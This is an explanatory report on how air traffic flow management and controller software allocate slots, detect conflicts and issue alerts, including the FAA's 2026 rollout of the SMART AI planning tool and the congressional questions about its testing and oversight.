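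The software assigns slots by a method called ration by schedule. It ranks flights by their originally scheduled landing times and ignores any delays or cancellations the airlines have reported since. Suppose airlines X and Y have six flights due at one airport a minute apart, and low cloud limits the airport to one landing every 3 minutes from 10:00. The last two columns show what happens if X then cancels its 10:02 flight.

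| Flight | Scheduled landing | Slot | Delay (min) | Slot after the cancellation | Delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 | 10:00 | 0 |
| Y1 | 10:01 | 10:03 | 2 | 10:03 | 2 |
| X2 | 10:02 | 10:06 | 4 | Cancelled | – |
| Y2 | 10:03 | 10:09 | 6 | 10:09 | 6 |
| X3 | 10:04 | 10:12 | 8 | 10:06 | 2 |
| Y3 | 10:05 | 10:15 | 10 | 10:12 | 7 |
| Total | | | 30 | | 17 |

Airline X keeps the 10:06 slot after cancelling the flight, so it can give the slot to its flight X3. That frees the 10:12 slot, and flight Y3 moves up into it. The FAA calls this gap-filling "compression."

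The total delay falls by 13 minutes, but 4 of those belonged to the cancelled flight and would disappear even if X told nobody about the cancellation. In that case, the other five flights would keep their slots and wait a total of 26 minutes. Nobody would land at 10:06, because the flights that could have used the slot would still be on the ground hundreds of miles away. Reporting the cancellation at once saves X 6 minutes and Y 3, whereas a ground handler with a late aircraft may gain by keeping quiet.

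The FAA adopted ration by schedule in 1998 because the previous method, which ranked flights by their latest estimated landing times, discouraged airlines from reporting delays. Suppose X2 has a technical fault and can't land before 10:06. Under ration by schedule it still has the 10:06 slot, so X loses nothing by reporting the fault. Under the old method, reporting it would have moved X2 behind all the others, to 10:15. X's total delay would have risen from 12 minutes to 18, while Y's would have fallen from 18 to 12.

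Compression also benefits an airline that can't use its own empty slot. If X3 can't arrive before 10:08, it is too late for the 10:06 slot, so the software moves Y2 up from 10:09 to 10:06 and gives airline X the 10:09 slot in exchange. X3 takes that slot, and Y3 moves up to 10:12. The five flights again wait 17 minutes in total, but now three flights each gain 3 minutes. An airline with only one flight in the programme gets little because it has no second flight to move up, so the method favours airlines with many flights at the airport.

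Some flights are exempt, including those already in the air and most of those coming from abroad. They still take up landing slots, so other flights absorb their delay. If Y3 were already airborne, it would get the 10:06 slot and wait one minute. X2, Y2 and X3 would each move back 3 minutes, and the total delay would still be 30 minutes. Traffic managers often exempt long flights as well, because these have to leave before anyone knows whether the fog will clear. If it clears early, managers can release nearby flights and use the recovered capacity within an hour or so, but a flight from the other coast can't recover the time it has already spent waiting.

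Airlines can't veto a programme. They can argue about it with the Command Center, and once it starts they can cancel flights or swap slots among their own flights. The tower holds each aircraft until its assigned take-off time, even if the dispatcher ignores it. The software has authority over individual flights, but managers set the number it depends on most, the hourly landing rate. If they allow 20 landings an hour at an airport that could have handled 24, a five-hour programme wastes 20 landing slots, however well the software allocates the rest.

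### How Europe assigns take-off times

European flow managers have to protect airspace more often than runways. When a flow manager in a control centre expects too much traffic in a sector, they ask EUROCONTROL's Network Manager for a "regulation", a limit on how many flights may enter per hour. An algorithm called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation then spaces the flights out.

The software first estimates when each flight would reach the sector if there were no limit, and ranks the flights in that order. It then gives each one the next free entry time and subtracts the flying time between the departure airport and the sector to get a calculated take-off time. Suppose a sector can accept 20 flights an hour from 10:00, or one every 3 minutes. A flight planned to take off at 09:24 would get there 40 minutes later, at 10:04, but the first free entry time is 10:12. Its calculated take-off time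 is therefore 09:32. At an airport with A-CDM, the departure sequencer sets the flight's TSAT so that it can take off at that time.

The ranking can change as airlines file or amend their flight plans. The Network Manager normally sends the calculated take-off time two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. If a flight crosses several restricted sectors, the algorithm applies the longest delay and fits the flight into the other sectors at the times that result. A flight that would wait 12 minutes for one sector and 20 for another waits 20, even if this gives the first sector one flight too many then.

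The flight may take off from 5 minutes before its calculated time until 10 minutes after it. This window is about as long as the average delay of a flight held on the ground. In the example, it runs from 09:27 to 09:42, so the flight could enter the sector at any time from 10:07 to 10:22. Six flights with entry times 3 minutes apart, from 10:12 to 10:27, could all arrive at 10:22 without breaking the rules. The algorithm can keep the hourly total near the limit, but the sector's controllers still have to deal with the bunching.

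European law makes these times binding mainly through the tower. Under EU Regulation 255/2010, airlines must build flow measures into their plans and tell their pilots about them. The tower must include the calculated take-off time in the clearance and make sure flights keep to it. If 80% or fewer of an airport's restricted flights comply over a year, air traffic control there has to explain why and report what it has done in response. Airlines face a more immediate penalty, because a flight that misses its window needs a new time, which may be much later.

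Flights carrying heads of state are exempt from flow-management delays, as are search and rescue, medical evacuation and firefighting flights. National authorities can approve other exemptions. Flights that are already airborne or come from outside the area covered by European flow management also avoid these delays, but they use up capacity, so the remaining flights wait longer.

An airline can ask the Network Manager to swap the times of two of its flights, or to swap with another airline that agrees, if the same regulation is delaying both flights. A European airline has no special claim to the slot of a flight it cancels, so it can benefit from swapping first. Suppose the six flights in the American example were flying to a European airport, and X cancelled X2. If the algorithm moved everyone up in order, Y2 would get 10:06, X3 would get 10:09 and Y3 would get 10:12. The total delay would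 again be 17 minutes, but X would save only 3 minutes instead of 6. X could save the other 3 by swapping X2 with X3 before cancelling. Airlines therefore have less incentive to report cancellations early than in the United States, and they have to know to swap first to get the full benefit.

The algorithm keeps searching for better take-off times after it has issued the first ones. By default, it applies an improvement automatically and notifies the airline. An airline can choose to receive proposals instead, and if it doesn't accept one by the deadline, the old time stands. An airline might prefer proposals when its passengers are still in the terminal, because the aircraft may not be able to meet an earlier take-off time.

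Airlines can also avoid a delay by filing a route around the restricted sector. A detour of 60 nautical miles takes an airliner about 7.5 minutes and burns perhaps 100 gallons of fuel, but it may be worthwhile if it saves half an hour. Staff at the Network Manager can change the algorithm's result by hand, and a control centre can ask them to relax or cancel the regulation. A pilot has no practical way to refuse the assigned takeoff time, because taking off still requires a clearance.

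### What the FAA bought

On 22 June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for two related systems. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) gives the contract's value as $875 million over 12 years.

The first system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), is to become the Command Center's main technical platform. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), it will combine flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate traffic and capacity limits. Command Center managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes, including small local reroutes around storms.

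SMART is an enhancement within FMDS that works further ahead. The FAA wants it to find congestion days, weeks or even months in advance and to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems and sets the goal of "zero delays at the start of the day". In the fact sheet, "potential conflicts" generally means too many flights needing the same runway or airspace, not two aircraft about to lose separation.

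The case for such a tool is fairly strong. A ground delay programme shares out scarce capacity after planners have recognised the shortage, and its software doesn't look for unused airspace nearby. The FAA has acknowledged that it reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them, and that its staff often have to gather weather and capacity data from many screens and spreadsheets. SMART combines about 200 data streams. Pope's (2026) *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* lists weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them. If SMART can predict at 08:00 that a sector will be overloaded at noon, planners may be able to reroute a few flights instead of delaying dozens.

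It is still unclear how well SMART predicts. Neither the June announcement nor the fact sheet names the type of AI model or gives its forecasting errors. By contrast, anyone with the schedule and the landing rate can check a ration-by-schedule allocation by hand, as in the table above. The missing information also matters for fairness, because Air Space Intelligence sells Flyways to airlines, and those that don't buy it may want evidence that SMART treats their flights the same way as customers' flights.

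The FAA began using SMART on 21 September, three months after signing the contract, for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It then extended SMART to the control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). On 10 November the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

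### Who can refuse a SMART recommendation

A scheduling recommendation goes through several offices before it affects a flight, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). FAA specialists in Washington analyse the program's data and send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities that control the airspace concerned. Managers at each facility decide whether to use them.

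Suppose SMART forecasts that thunderstorms will push too many southbound flights into one sector and suggests sending four of them further west. The specialists can reject the suggestion if the weather data look wrong. If they pass it on, a manager at the centre responsible for the western route may refuse it because two controllers have called in sick. If the manager accepts, the captain or the dispatcher can still reject the new flight plan, for example because the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel for the longer route.

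If any of these people fails to respond, the flight keeps its original route. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, SMART at most suggests, and it doesn't act when a time limit expires. An outage should also have mild consequences as long as planners can still work without SMART. They would lose forecasts, but radar, radios and the ground delay programme would keep working.

It's less clear what happens inside a facility after its manager approves a recommendation. A controller can always refuse to put an aircraft where it would be unsafe. But a traffic specialist who thinks a reroute is a poor idea may find it hard to refuse one that Washington, the Command Center and the local manager have all approved. Each office may also assume that another has checked the recommendation. The number of people who can refuse is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone will. A record of refusals and the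 reasons for them would be better.

### What the first 180 flights can show

By 10 November, according to the FAA, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes. On average, each one saved 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. A Boeing 737 burns about 130 gallons in ten minutes of flight, so the two averages are compatible if some of the aircraft were smaller or some of the minutes were saved on the ground.

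The numbers are small so far, averaging 3.6 flights a day over 50 days at three airports that together handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings daily. The total saving is about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons of fuel, which BigGo Finance valued at around $62,000, or just under $345 per flight. Shepardson had reported that the FAA would first use the tool to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, but the November figures cover only reroutes.

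It would be unfair to compare $62,000 with the price of the whole contract, since most of the country didn't have SMART yet and the contract also pays for FMDS. Spread evenly, the contract costs about $73 million a year. At $345 per flight, fuel savings alone would cover that if SMART improved about 580 flights a day, or 1.3% of American traffic. Counting the value of passengers' and crews' time would lower the required number. Improving 580 flights a day doesn't seem out of reach for a good planning tool, but it is about 160 times the rate of the first 50 days. At that rate, the Washington specialists would also have to review a recommendation every two and a half minutes, day and night, with much less time for each one than they have now.

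A bigger problem is that the FAA has not published a comparison group. To calculate a saving of 10 minutes, it has to estimate what the flight would have done without SMART. The FAA may have compared each new route with the one the airline had filed. But airline dispatchers and traffic managers were already rerouting flights before September, and they might have found some of the same improvements an hour later. In that case, SMART saved only the difference between its route and theirs.

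The choice of flights also raises the average. People accepted these 180 reroutes because they expected them to help, so the average excludes recommendations they rejected and flights for which SMART found no improvement. The figures may also leave out delays to other flights. If a rerouted flight saves 10 minutes but makes its new sector busier, and three other flights lose 4 minutes each as a result, the four flights together lose 2 minutes.

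A randomized test would measure the effect of the recommendations better than a comparison of average delays in the Washington area before and after the launch. Savings of 36 minutes a day, divided among 2,000 flights, come to about one second per flight, and a single thunderstorm would hide an effect that small. In a randomized test, evaluators would take the recommendations that the specialists consider safe and useful, pass on a random half of them, and record what happens to the flights in both halves. If delays have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 minutes between two groups of 180 flights, so a real saving of 10 minutes would stand out clearly. Evaluators would also need to measure delays to neighbouring flights. Withholding a recommendation would do little harm, because the flight would follow its existing plan.

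### The dispute over the rollout

Airlines publicly supported the project in June. Chris Sununu, chief executive of the trade association Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said the software was commercially proven and already in use at major airlines. That experience is relevant, but a dispatcher choosing routes for one airline has a different task from a public agency balancing the interests of all airlines.

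By September some airlines were less comfortable. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that shortly before the launch they couldn't find out whether they could opt out. BigGo Finance reported that airlines had warned of unnecessary cancellations if the change was too abrupt, though the heads of Delta and American have since backed the tool. An airline can want better flow management and still object to learning the details only a few days in advance.

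Congress was also divided over it. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, had some of his worries eased by a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford. A week later, Beyer helped lead a letter calling for a pause.

In that letter, dated 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and about two dozen other lawmakers told Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They objected to trying out the tool around Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. They also said several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. The letter doesn't name those sources, but BigGo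 Finance reports that the controllers' union has also complained that the FAA didn't consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART.

The comparison with the collision is a little misleading, because SMART plans traffic before departure and has no role in keeping a particular helicopter away from a particular airliner. The lawmakers' detailed questions are more relevant. They asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put the system into service, whether anyone had signed a safety risk assessment, and whether officials had skipped any steps to meet the September date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage, whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether the FAA records such overrides.

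The lawmakers also asked about a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, have an independent reviewer check an assessment of its effects, and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the category because it only plans traffic. If the department had decided that, the lawmakers asked to see the decision in writing.

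The lawmakers also understood that the launch would begin a 90-day evaluation before any nationwide use, and they asked what data the FAA would collect, who would judge the results and what would count as success. A 90-day evaluation starting on 21 September would have ended on 20 December. The FAA announced the national expansion on 10 November, after 50 days. The published results (180 reroutes and two averages) don't explain the decision to move early, though the FAA may have had good reasons for it. Pope and Ryan noted that the announcement left the lawmakers' questions about testing and training unanswered.

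Duffy had replied to the letter on television on 13 October, calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and promising that controllers would stay in charge. His department added that the tool produces recommendations for experts to consider and doesn't manage aircraft in flight. These statements address the fear that software might start steering aircraft, but not the questions about testing. They also fit poorly with the June announcement, in which Duffy promised that the two new systems would "fundamentally reshape how the airspace is managged". A tool can do that without issuing clearances, but only if people follow its advice often enough for its errors to matter.

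Other critics objected that the tool wouldn't solve air traffic control's bigger problems, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. SMART can account for a shortage of controllers and suggest routes around an understaffed sector, but it can't staff the sector. On 14 October Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported a request that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review how the FAA had assessed the risks.

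Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country for nearly five hours. *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reported that an estimated 1.5 million passengers had flights cancelled. The timing raised suspicions about SMART, but the FAA ruled it out as a contributor. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that the agency said SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

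That is a good reason to doubt that SMART caused the failure, and nothing published so far suggests that it did. But the argument may weaken once FMDS is the Command Center's core system and SMART runs within it. Planners will then depend on both, and the FAA will need to show that a fault in one can't disable the other.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote to the FAA again. They criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked what data the FAA had used to validate it and what backups would keep traffic moving if it failed. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. If the reports are true, such retaliation would undermine the main safeguard, which is that staff are willing to refuse a recommendation. The FAA declined to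 comment publicly and promised to reply to the lawmakers directly. They had asked for an answer by 30 November. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *FAA Administrator to Testify at Aviation Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists Bedford as the only witness at a hearing on air traffic modernisation the following day.

The FAA could still complete the original 90-day evaluation. But by extending SMART to all 22 centres, it has given up the simplest comparison, which was between centres that use the tool and centres that don't.

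## What do controllers' tools detect, advise and decide?

Flow managers do most of their work before an aircraft leaves its stand. Once it moves, controllers in the tower, approach control and the en route centres take over, and nearly all of them work with software. Some of this software informs them by showing where an aircraft is or warning of a danger, and some advises them by proposing a route, a sequence or a speed. A small part acts, which here means it completes a step without waiting for approval.

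### Tracking aircraft on the ground

Tower controllers can't see every aircraft they are responsible for at night, in fog or when a terminal blocks their view. Surface radar detects anything that reflects radio waves, but its echoes don't include callsigns. Multilateration can supply them, using signals from aircraft transponders. Several receivers around the airport pick up the same signal at slightly different times, and software converts each time difference into a difference in distance. If one receiver gets the signal 100 nanoseconds before another, the aircraft is about 30 metres closer to it. With three or more receivers, the software can work out a position on the ground. Many aircraft and vehicles also use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their position, which they get from satellite navigation.

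The FAA (2026) counts 44 American airports with the fuller surveillance systems, ASDE-X and ASSC. On these systems' screens, a vehicle without a transmitter appears as a blue diamond with no name. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada jet that had just landed at New York's LaGuardia airport struck a fire vehicle that had no transmitter. The FAA then sped up a plan to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles, but it has so far relied on grants and encouragement to get airports and airlines to equip theirs.

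Another 220 towers had no surface surveillance and are getting a simpler display, based on ADS-B broadcasts, under the Surface Awareness Initiative. The display was working at 100 of them by 2 September, and 44 more should follow by the end of the year, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). Since the display depends on those broadcasts, a truck without a transmitter probably won't appear on it, even as a blue diamond. The larger airports are replacing old radars. Reagan National was the sixth to get the new model, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Installs Brand-New Surface Movement Radar* (2026), and the FAA plans replacements at 44 airports by the end of 2028.

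These displays inform controllers, and the more complete systems can also warn of a runway incursion, meaning that someone or something is on a runway, or too close to it, when the runway should be clear. The software projects each track forward and sounds an alarm if, for example, an aircraft is about to land on an occupied runway.

Choosing when the alarm should sound is hard. A truck at 30 km/h needs about 22 seconds to cover the roughly 180 metres between the holding lines on either side of a runway. If it enters when a landing aircraft is 30 seconds away, it will be clear with 8 seconds to spare, unless the driver stops. An alarm set at 30 seconds would therefore sound for some crossings that would have ended safely. If the alarm sounded at 15 seconds and the controller needed 5 seconds to react and speak, the warning would reach the crew when the aircraft was only about 700 metres from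 the runway. If the controller says nothing, the crew and the driver both carry on, except where runway status lights warn them directly.

The FAA is also installing two cheaper aids. Approach Runway Verification, installed at more than 260 facilities, warns the controller when an arriving aircraft has lined up with the wrong runway or a taxiway. The Runway Incursion Device, installed at more than 56 towers, reminds controllers that a runway is occupied or closed. The announcements include the number of installations but not the rates of false or missed alerts.

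Incursion counts can't fill that gap on their own. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) reports 1,679 incursions in FAA records for a single fiscal year. It also reports that the FAA identifies problem locations by raw count, for instance three incursions in a calendar year, so a busy airport can qualify with a lower rate than a quiet one. The busiest airports also tend to have the best equipment, so comparing counts alone could make the equipment look harmful.

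### Taxi routes and remote towers

*Deep4Air* (2020), a paper on camera surveillance, lists four functions of an advanced surface system: surveillance, control, routing and guidance. The routing software treats the taxiways as a network and looks for the quickest path through it. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 8 metres a second covers a 1,440-metre route in 3 minutes and a 1,760-metre route in 3 minutes 40 seconds. If another aircraft would delay it by a minute on the shorter route, the longer one is 20 seconds quicker.

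The controller accepts the route or changes it. At airports with automatic guidance, the system then switches on the green centreline lights ahead of the aircraft and switches them off behind it, and the crew follows them. The software acts without approval for each light, but only within a route that a controller has accepted. Where the route meets a runway, a row of red lights called a stop bar normally stays lit until the controller turns it off. Unlike pilots in the air, a crew in doubt about the lights can stop and ask.

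A remote tower replaces the windows with cameras and screens. Controllers in Sundsvall began handling traffic at Örnsköldsvik, in northern Sweden, in 2015, and controllers at Swanwick, in Hampshire, have handled London City's since 2021. *Deep4Air* describes networks of up to 14 cameras, three to seven of which cover a runway and its surroundings. Software can label each aircraft on the screen with its callsign, highlight moving objects and add infrared at night.

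All of that is information for the controller, who gives the same clearances as before. But the technology can mislead controllers in new ways. For example, if the picture arrives one second late, a landing aircraft is about 70 metres further on than it appears. The technology also makes it practical for one controller to look after two or three quiet airports, so someone must decide when their combined traffic is too much for one person.

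### Working out whether two aircraft will come too close

Most tools for airborne traffic depend on trajectory prediction. The simplest method assumes an aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. Longer forecasts also use the flight plan, the wind and the usual performance of the aircraft type. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which manages European air traffic research, describes work by Airbus, Thales and the British air traffic company NATS on replacing the standard performance values with predictions sent from each aircraft's flight computer. That computer has the aircraft's actual weight, which strongly affects how fast the aircraft climbs.

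Suppose two aircraft at the same level both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A starts at (0, 0) and flies east. B starts at (40, −36), which is 40 miles east and 36 miles south of A, and flies north. After *t* minutes, A is at (8t, 0) and B is at (40, −36 + 8t), so the distance *d* between them is given by

d² = (40 − 8t)² + (−36 + 8t)²

The distance is smallest when its derivative is zero, which gives 16t = 76 and t = 4.75 minutes. A is then at (38, 0) and B at (40, 2), so they are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 miles, apart. The required minimum is 5 miles, so the software reports a conflict. Setting d to 5 shows that the aircraft would be too close for 44 seconds, starting after 4 minutes 23 seconds. A real tool also compares heights and repeats the check for every pair of aircraft, which means 435 pairs in a sector of 30.

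The controller could slow A, which reaches the crossing point second. A would have to fly about 37 knots slower from the start to stay 5 miles from B, and an airliner can't lose that much speed at once. A turn or a change of height would be more practical. If the controller had known about the conflict 20 minutes before the closest point, slowing A by 9 knots would have been enough.

### Why a longer warning brings more false alerts

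Nine knots is also less than an ordinary error in a wind forecast. If A meets a headwind 10 knots stronger than forecast, it will be 3.3 miles behind its predicted position after 20 minutes (10 × 20/60). B is flying across that wind, so it adjusts its heading to stay on its route and loses hardly any speed. The two pass 5.2 miles apart, so the controller did not need to slow A. If the headwind is 10 knots weaker than forecast, they pass half a mile apart.

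To avoid missing conflicts, a tool has to warn about some pairs of aircraft that are forecast to keep the required separation. The table assumes that the aircraft cross at right angles and at equal speed, that wind errors of up to 10 knots affect one of them, and that forecast passing distances are evenly distributed.

| Minutes ahead | Largest position error (miles) | Largest change in passing distance (miles) | Tool must warn below (miles) | False alerts |
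|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 19% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 32% |

Controllers' instructions, as well as wind, cause errors in trajectory forecasts. *A Data-Driven comparison of Trajectory Prediction methodologies using ADS-B data* (Pereboom, 2019) compared straight-line forecasts with recorded flights. The error was larger than the protected zone around the aircraft for one flight in ten after 5 minutes 20 seconds, and for three in ten after 9 minutes. Straight-line forecasts still detected conflicts best up to about 10 minutes ahead, and forecasts based on flight plans did better beyond that. Average deviations were up to three times larger below 30,000 feet, where controllers turn aircraft more often.

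Aircraft pairs that pass near the separation minimum are the hardest to classify. In *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025), the algorithms were less likely to detect a grazing conflict than one in which the aircraft would pass very close. Missing a grazing conflict is less dangerous, because a pair that passes 4.9 miles apart breaks the separation rule without coming near a collision.

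### Planning tools that look up to 20 minutes ahead

Medium-term conflict detection runs this kind of calculation continuously, often for a planning controller who works beside the one talking to the aircraft. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes a version that puts a buffer around each aircraft, sized to the uncertainty of the forecast, and checks whether the buffers overlap. *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* notes that the distance that triggers a warning can differ from the separation minimum.

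NATS introduced its version, iFACTS, at Swanwick at the end of 2011, and it looks up to 18 minutes ahead. According to FlightGlobal, it also warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance and lets a controller test a new clearance for conflicts before giving it. Engineers call this test a "what-if". A "what-else" function also checks the alternatives and shows which are free of conflicts, so it comes closer to advice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports better awareness of traffic and larger separation margins in simulations and in a shadow-mode trial, where the software runs alongside live operations without controlling them. The paper also reports that "what-else" was especially important in dense traffic.

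American controllers have been less satisfied with their equivalent, Conflict Probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reported that controllers generally thought it produced too many false or nuisance alerts. The paper also pooled 12 experiments on imperfect automation to estimate how accurate such a tool must be to help. It estimated that people do better with a tool that is right more than 65% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for that threshold ran from 39% to 72%.

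Whether Conflict Probe passed or failed depended on how Rein and colleagues counted. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts. It detects 8 of them, misses 2 and gives 12 false alerts. It is right about 986 pairs, or 98.6%, mostly because it correctly gives no alert for 978 pairs that are not in conflict. But a controller sees the 20 alerts, of which only 8, or 40%, are real. Comparisons of such tools should therefore include the share of alerts that are real and the number of missed conflicts.

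*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), a later FAA study, tested where to display the alerts. Eight controllers completed 12 sessions each. They used Conflict Probe only when it appeared on the main radar display, where it improved their performance. They found the excess yellow alerts, which mark possible near-conflicts, distracting. The benefit appeared even though a technical fault made the tool less reliable than planned in many sessions, but its size is hard to estimate from eight participants.

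A conflict detection tool can show the probability of a conflict instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, by Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, presents a concept for such a tool, which simulates each encounter many times with different winds, speeds and pilot delays. The display turns red if the aircraft come too close in more than 90% of the runs, orange between 40% and 90%, and green below that. Ten experts, only two of them controllers, rated the concept 8.2 out of 10 on average, but this rating doesn't measure its accuracy.

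### Conflict alert, the last warning from the ground

Conflict alert uses a much shorter forecast. EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for European systems give warning times of up to two minutes. For aircraft A and B above, an alert two minutes before the loss of separation would sound while they were still 27 miles apart. The controller must assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, choose a solution and transmit it. The crew must then read it back and manoeuvre in the time that remains. If a pilot reports that the onboard collision avoidance system has ordered a manoeuvre, the controller must not interfere.

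EUROCONTROL separates safety nets, such as conflict alert, from decision tools. A centre must ignore conflict alert when it calculates how many aircraft a sector can handle, but it may allow more traffic because controllers have a decision tool. Controllers therefore lose a backup if conflict alert fails, whereas the failure of a decision tool may leave them with more aircraft than they can manage without it.

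Many unneeded alerts come from aircraft that are about to level off. Suppose one is climbing through 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute and will stop at 31,000, below another at 32,000. A straight-line forecast puts them less than 1,000 feet apart in just over 30 seconds. The software could use the cleared height that the controller entered, but any mistake in that entry would carry over into the forecast. A better source may be the height the crew has selected on the autopilot, which many aircraft transmit. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* (2013) reports that exercises in Milan and Rome with such data produced earlier warnings and fewer nuisance alerts, but it gives no figures.

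In the most informative European test, SESAR replayed 11 days of radar recordings from the approach airspace around Lyon to compare the system in use there with a prototype, and an air traffic controller classified the alerts. In the United States, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) used how long alerts lasted, and whether and when controllers responded, to estimate how many were unnecessary. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experts reviewed every alert over 11 months in a part of West Africa's upper airspace.

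| Study | Alerts false or unneeded | Necessary alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| SESAR, Lyon, system in use | 51.6% | 6.2% |
| SESAR, Lyon, prototype | 54.6% | 4.7% |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues, en route | 62% | Not measured |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues, approach | 44% | Not measured |
| Wickens and colleagues, en route | 47% | Not measured |
| Diack and colleagues | 99.4% (313 of 315) | Not measured |

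In Lyon, the system in use missed about one necessary alert in 16, and the prototype missed one in 21. The real rates may be higher, because the controller classified alerts from the two systems, and an encounter that both missed may not have been counted. Under EUROCONTROL's suggested targets, a system should alert in at least 95% of necessary cases, but up to three in four of its alerts can be unneeded. This puts far more weight on avoiding misses than on avoiding distractions, which seems right when a useful alert comes up only about once in three hours, as it did in Lyon.

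The American percentages differ partly because an alert can be correct and still unnecessary. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often responded before the alert appeared. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which also used FAA field data, found that most safety alerts drew no response.

The West African result shows how badly a system can perform when its inputs disagree. In 229 of the 315 cases, the software failed to merge the radar and ADS-B positions of one aircraft and warned of a collision as if they were two. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 reported a higher workload and 7 said they suppressed the alerts. By contrast, Wickens and colleagues found no "cry wolf" effect, as facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to real ones. But about half of the alerts in their study were false, so the finding may not hold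 where nearly all are.

Shortening the forecast should reduce false alerts, but it leaves controllers less time to respond. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that a 2018 field study suggested cutting the forecast near airports from 40 seconds to 30 or 35. The agency then ran an eight-week simulation in which controllers from several facilities didn't know which setting they had. This was a sensible precaution because controllers who expect less warning may watch the screen more closely.

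### Handovers and data link

As a flight approaches a sector boundary, the software can offer it to the next controller, usually by making its label flash. Where the boundary separates two centres, their computers exchange the expected time, position and height without a phone call. The next controller accepts with a keystroke, and the first controller tells the crew to change frequency. If nobody accepts, the first controller keeps the flight and has to call the next controller or stop the aircraft from crossing. A flight 24 miles from the boundary, travelling at 8 miles a minute, will reach it in 3 minutes.

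Data link replaces some radio calls with text. A controller picks a message, such as a new altitude, from a menu. The crew replies that they will comply, cannot comply, or need more time. Text reduces mishearing and frees up busy frequencies, but a reply can take tens of seconds, so controllers still use the radio for anything urgent. Some centres let the software automatically send the instruction to change frequency once the next sector has accepted the flight.

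Data link also matters for future automation because a program that works out a clearance can send it as text, without having to imitate a controller's voice or understand a pilot's spoken reply. Where every aircraft has data link, communication is no longer an obstacle to machine-issued clearances.

### Ordering and spacing arrivals

An arrival manager forecasts when each flight would reach the runway, puts them in order and shows controllers how much time each should lose or gain. Suppose two flights would land at 10:20:00 and 10:20:30 but need to be 90 seconds apart. The second has to lose a minute. With 30 minutes of cruise left at 480 knots, it can do this by flying about 15 knots slower. With 10 minutes left, it would have to fly about 44 knots slower or take a longer path.

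The software keeps updating the landing order until a flight is close, then freezes that flight's place because later changes would undo work controllers have already done. Controllers can still swap flights by hand. Ignoring the advice creates no immediate danger, but the aircraft arrive bunched and the approach controller has less space to separate them.

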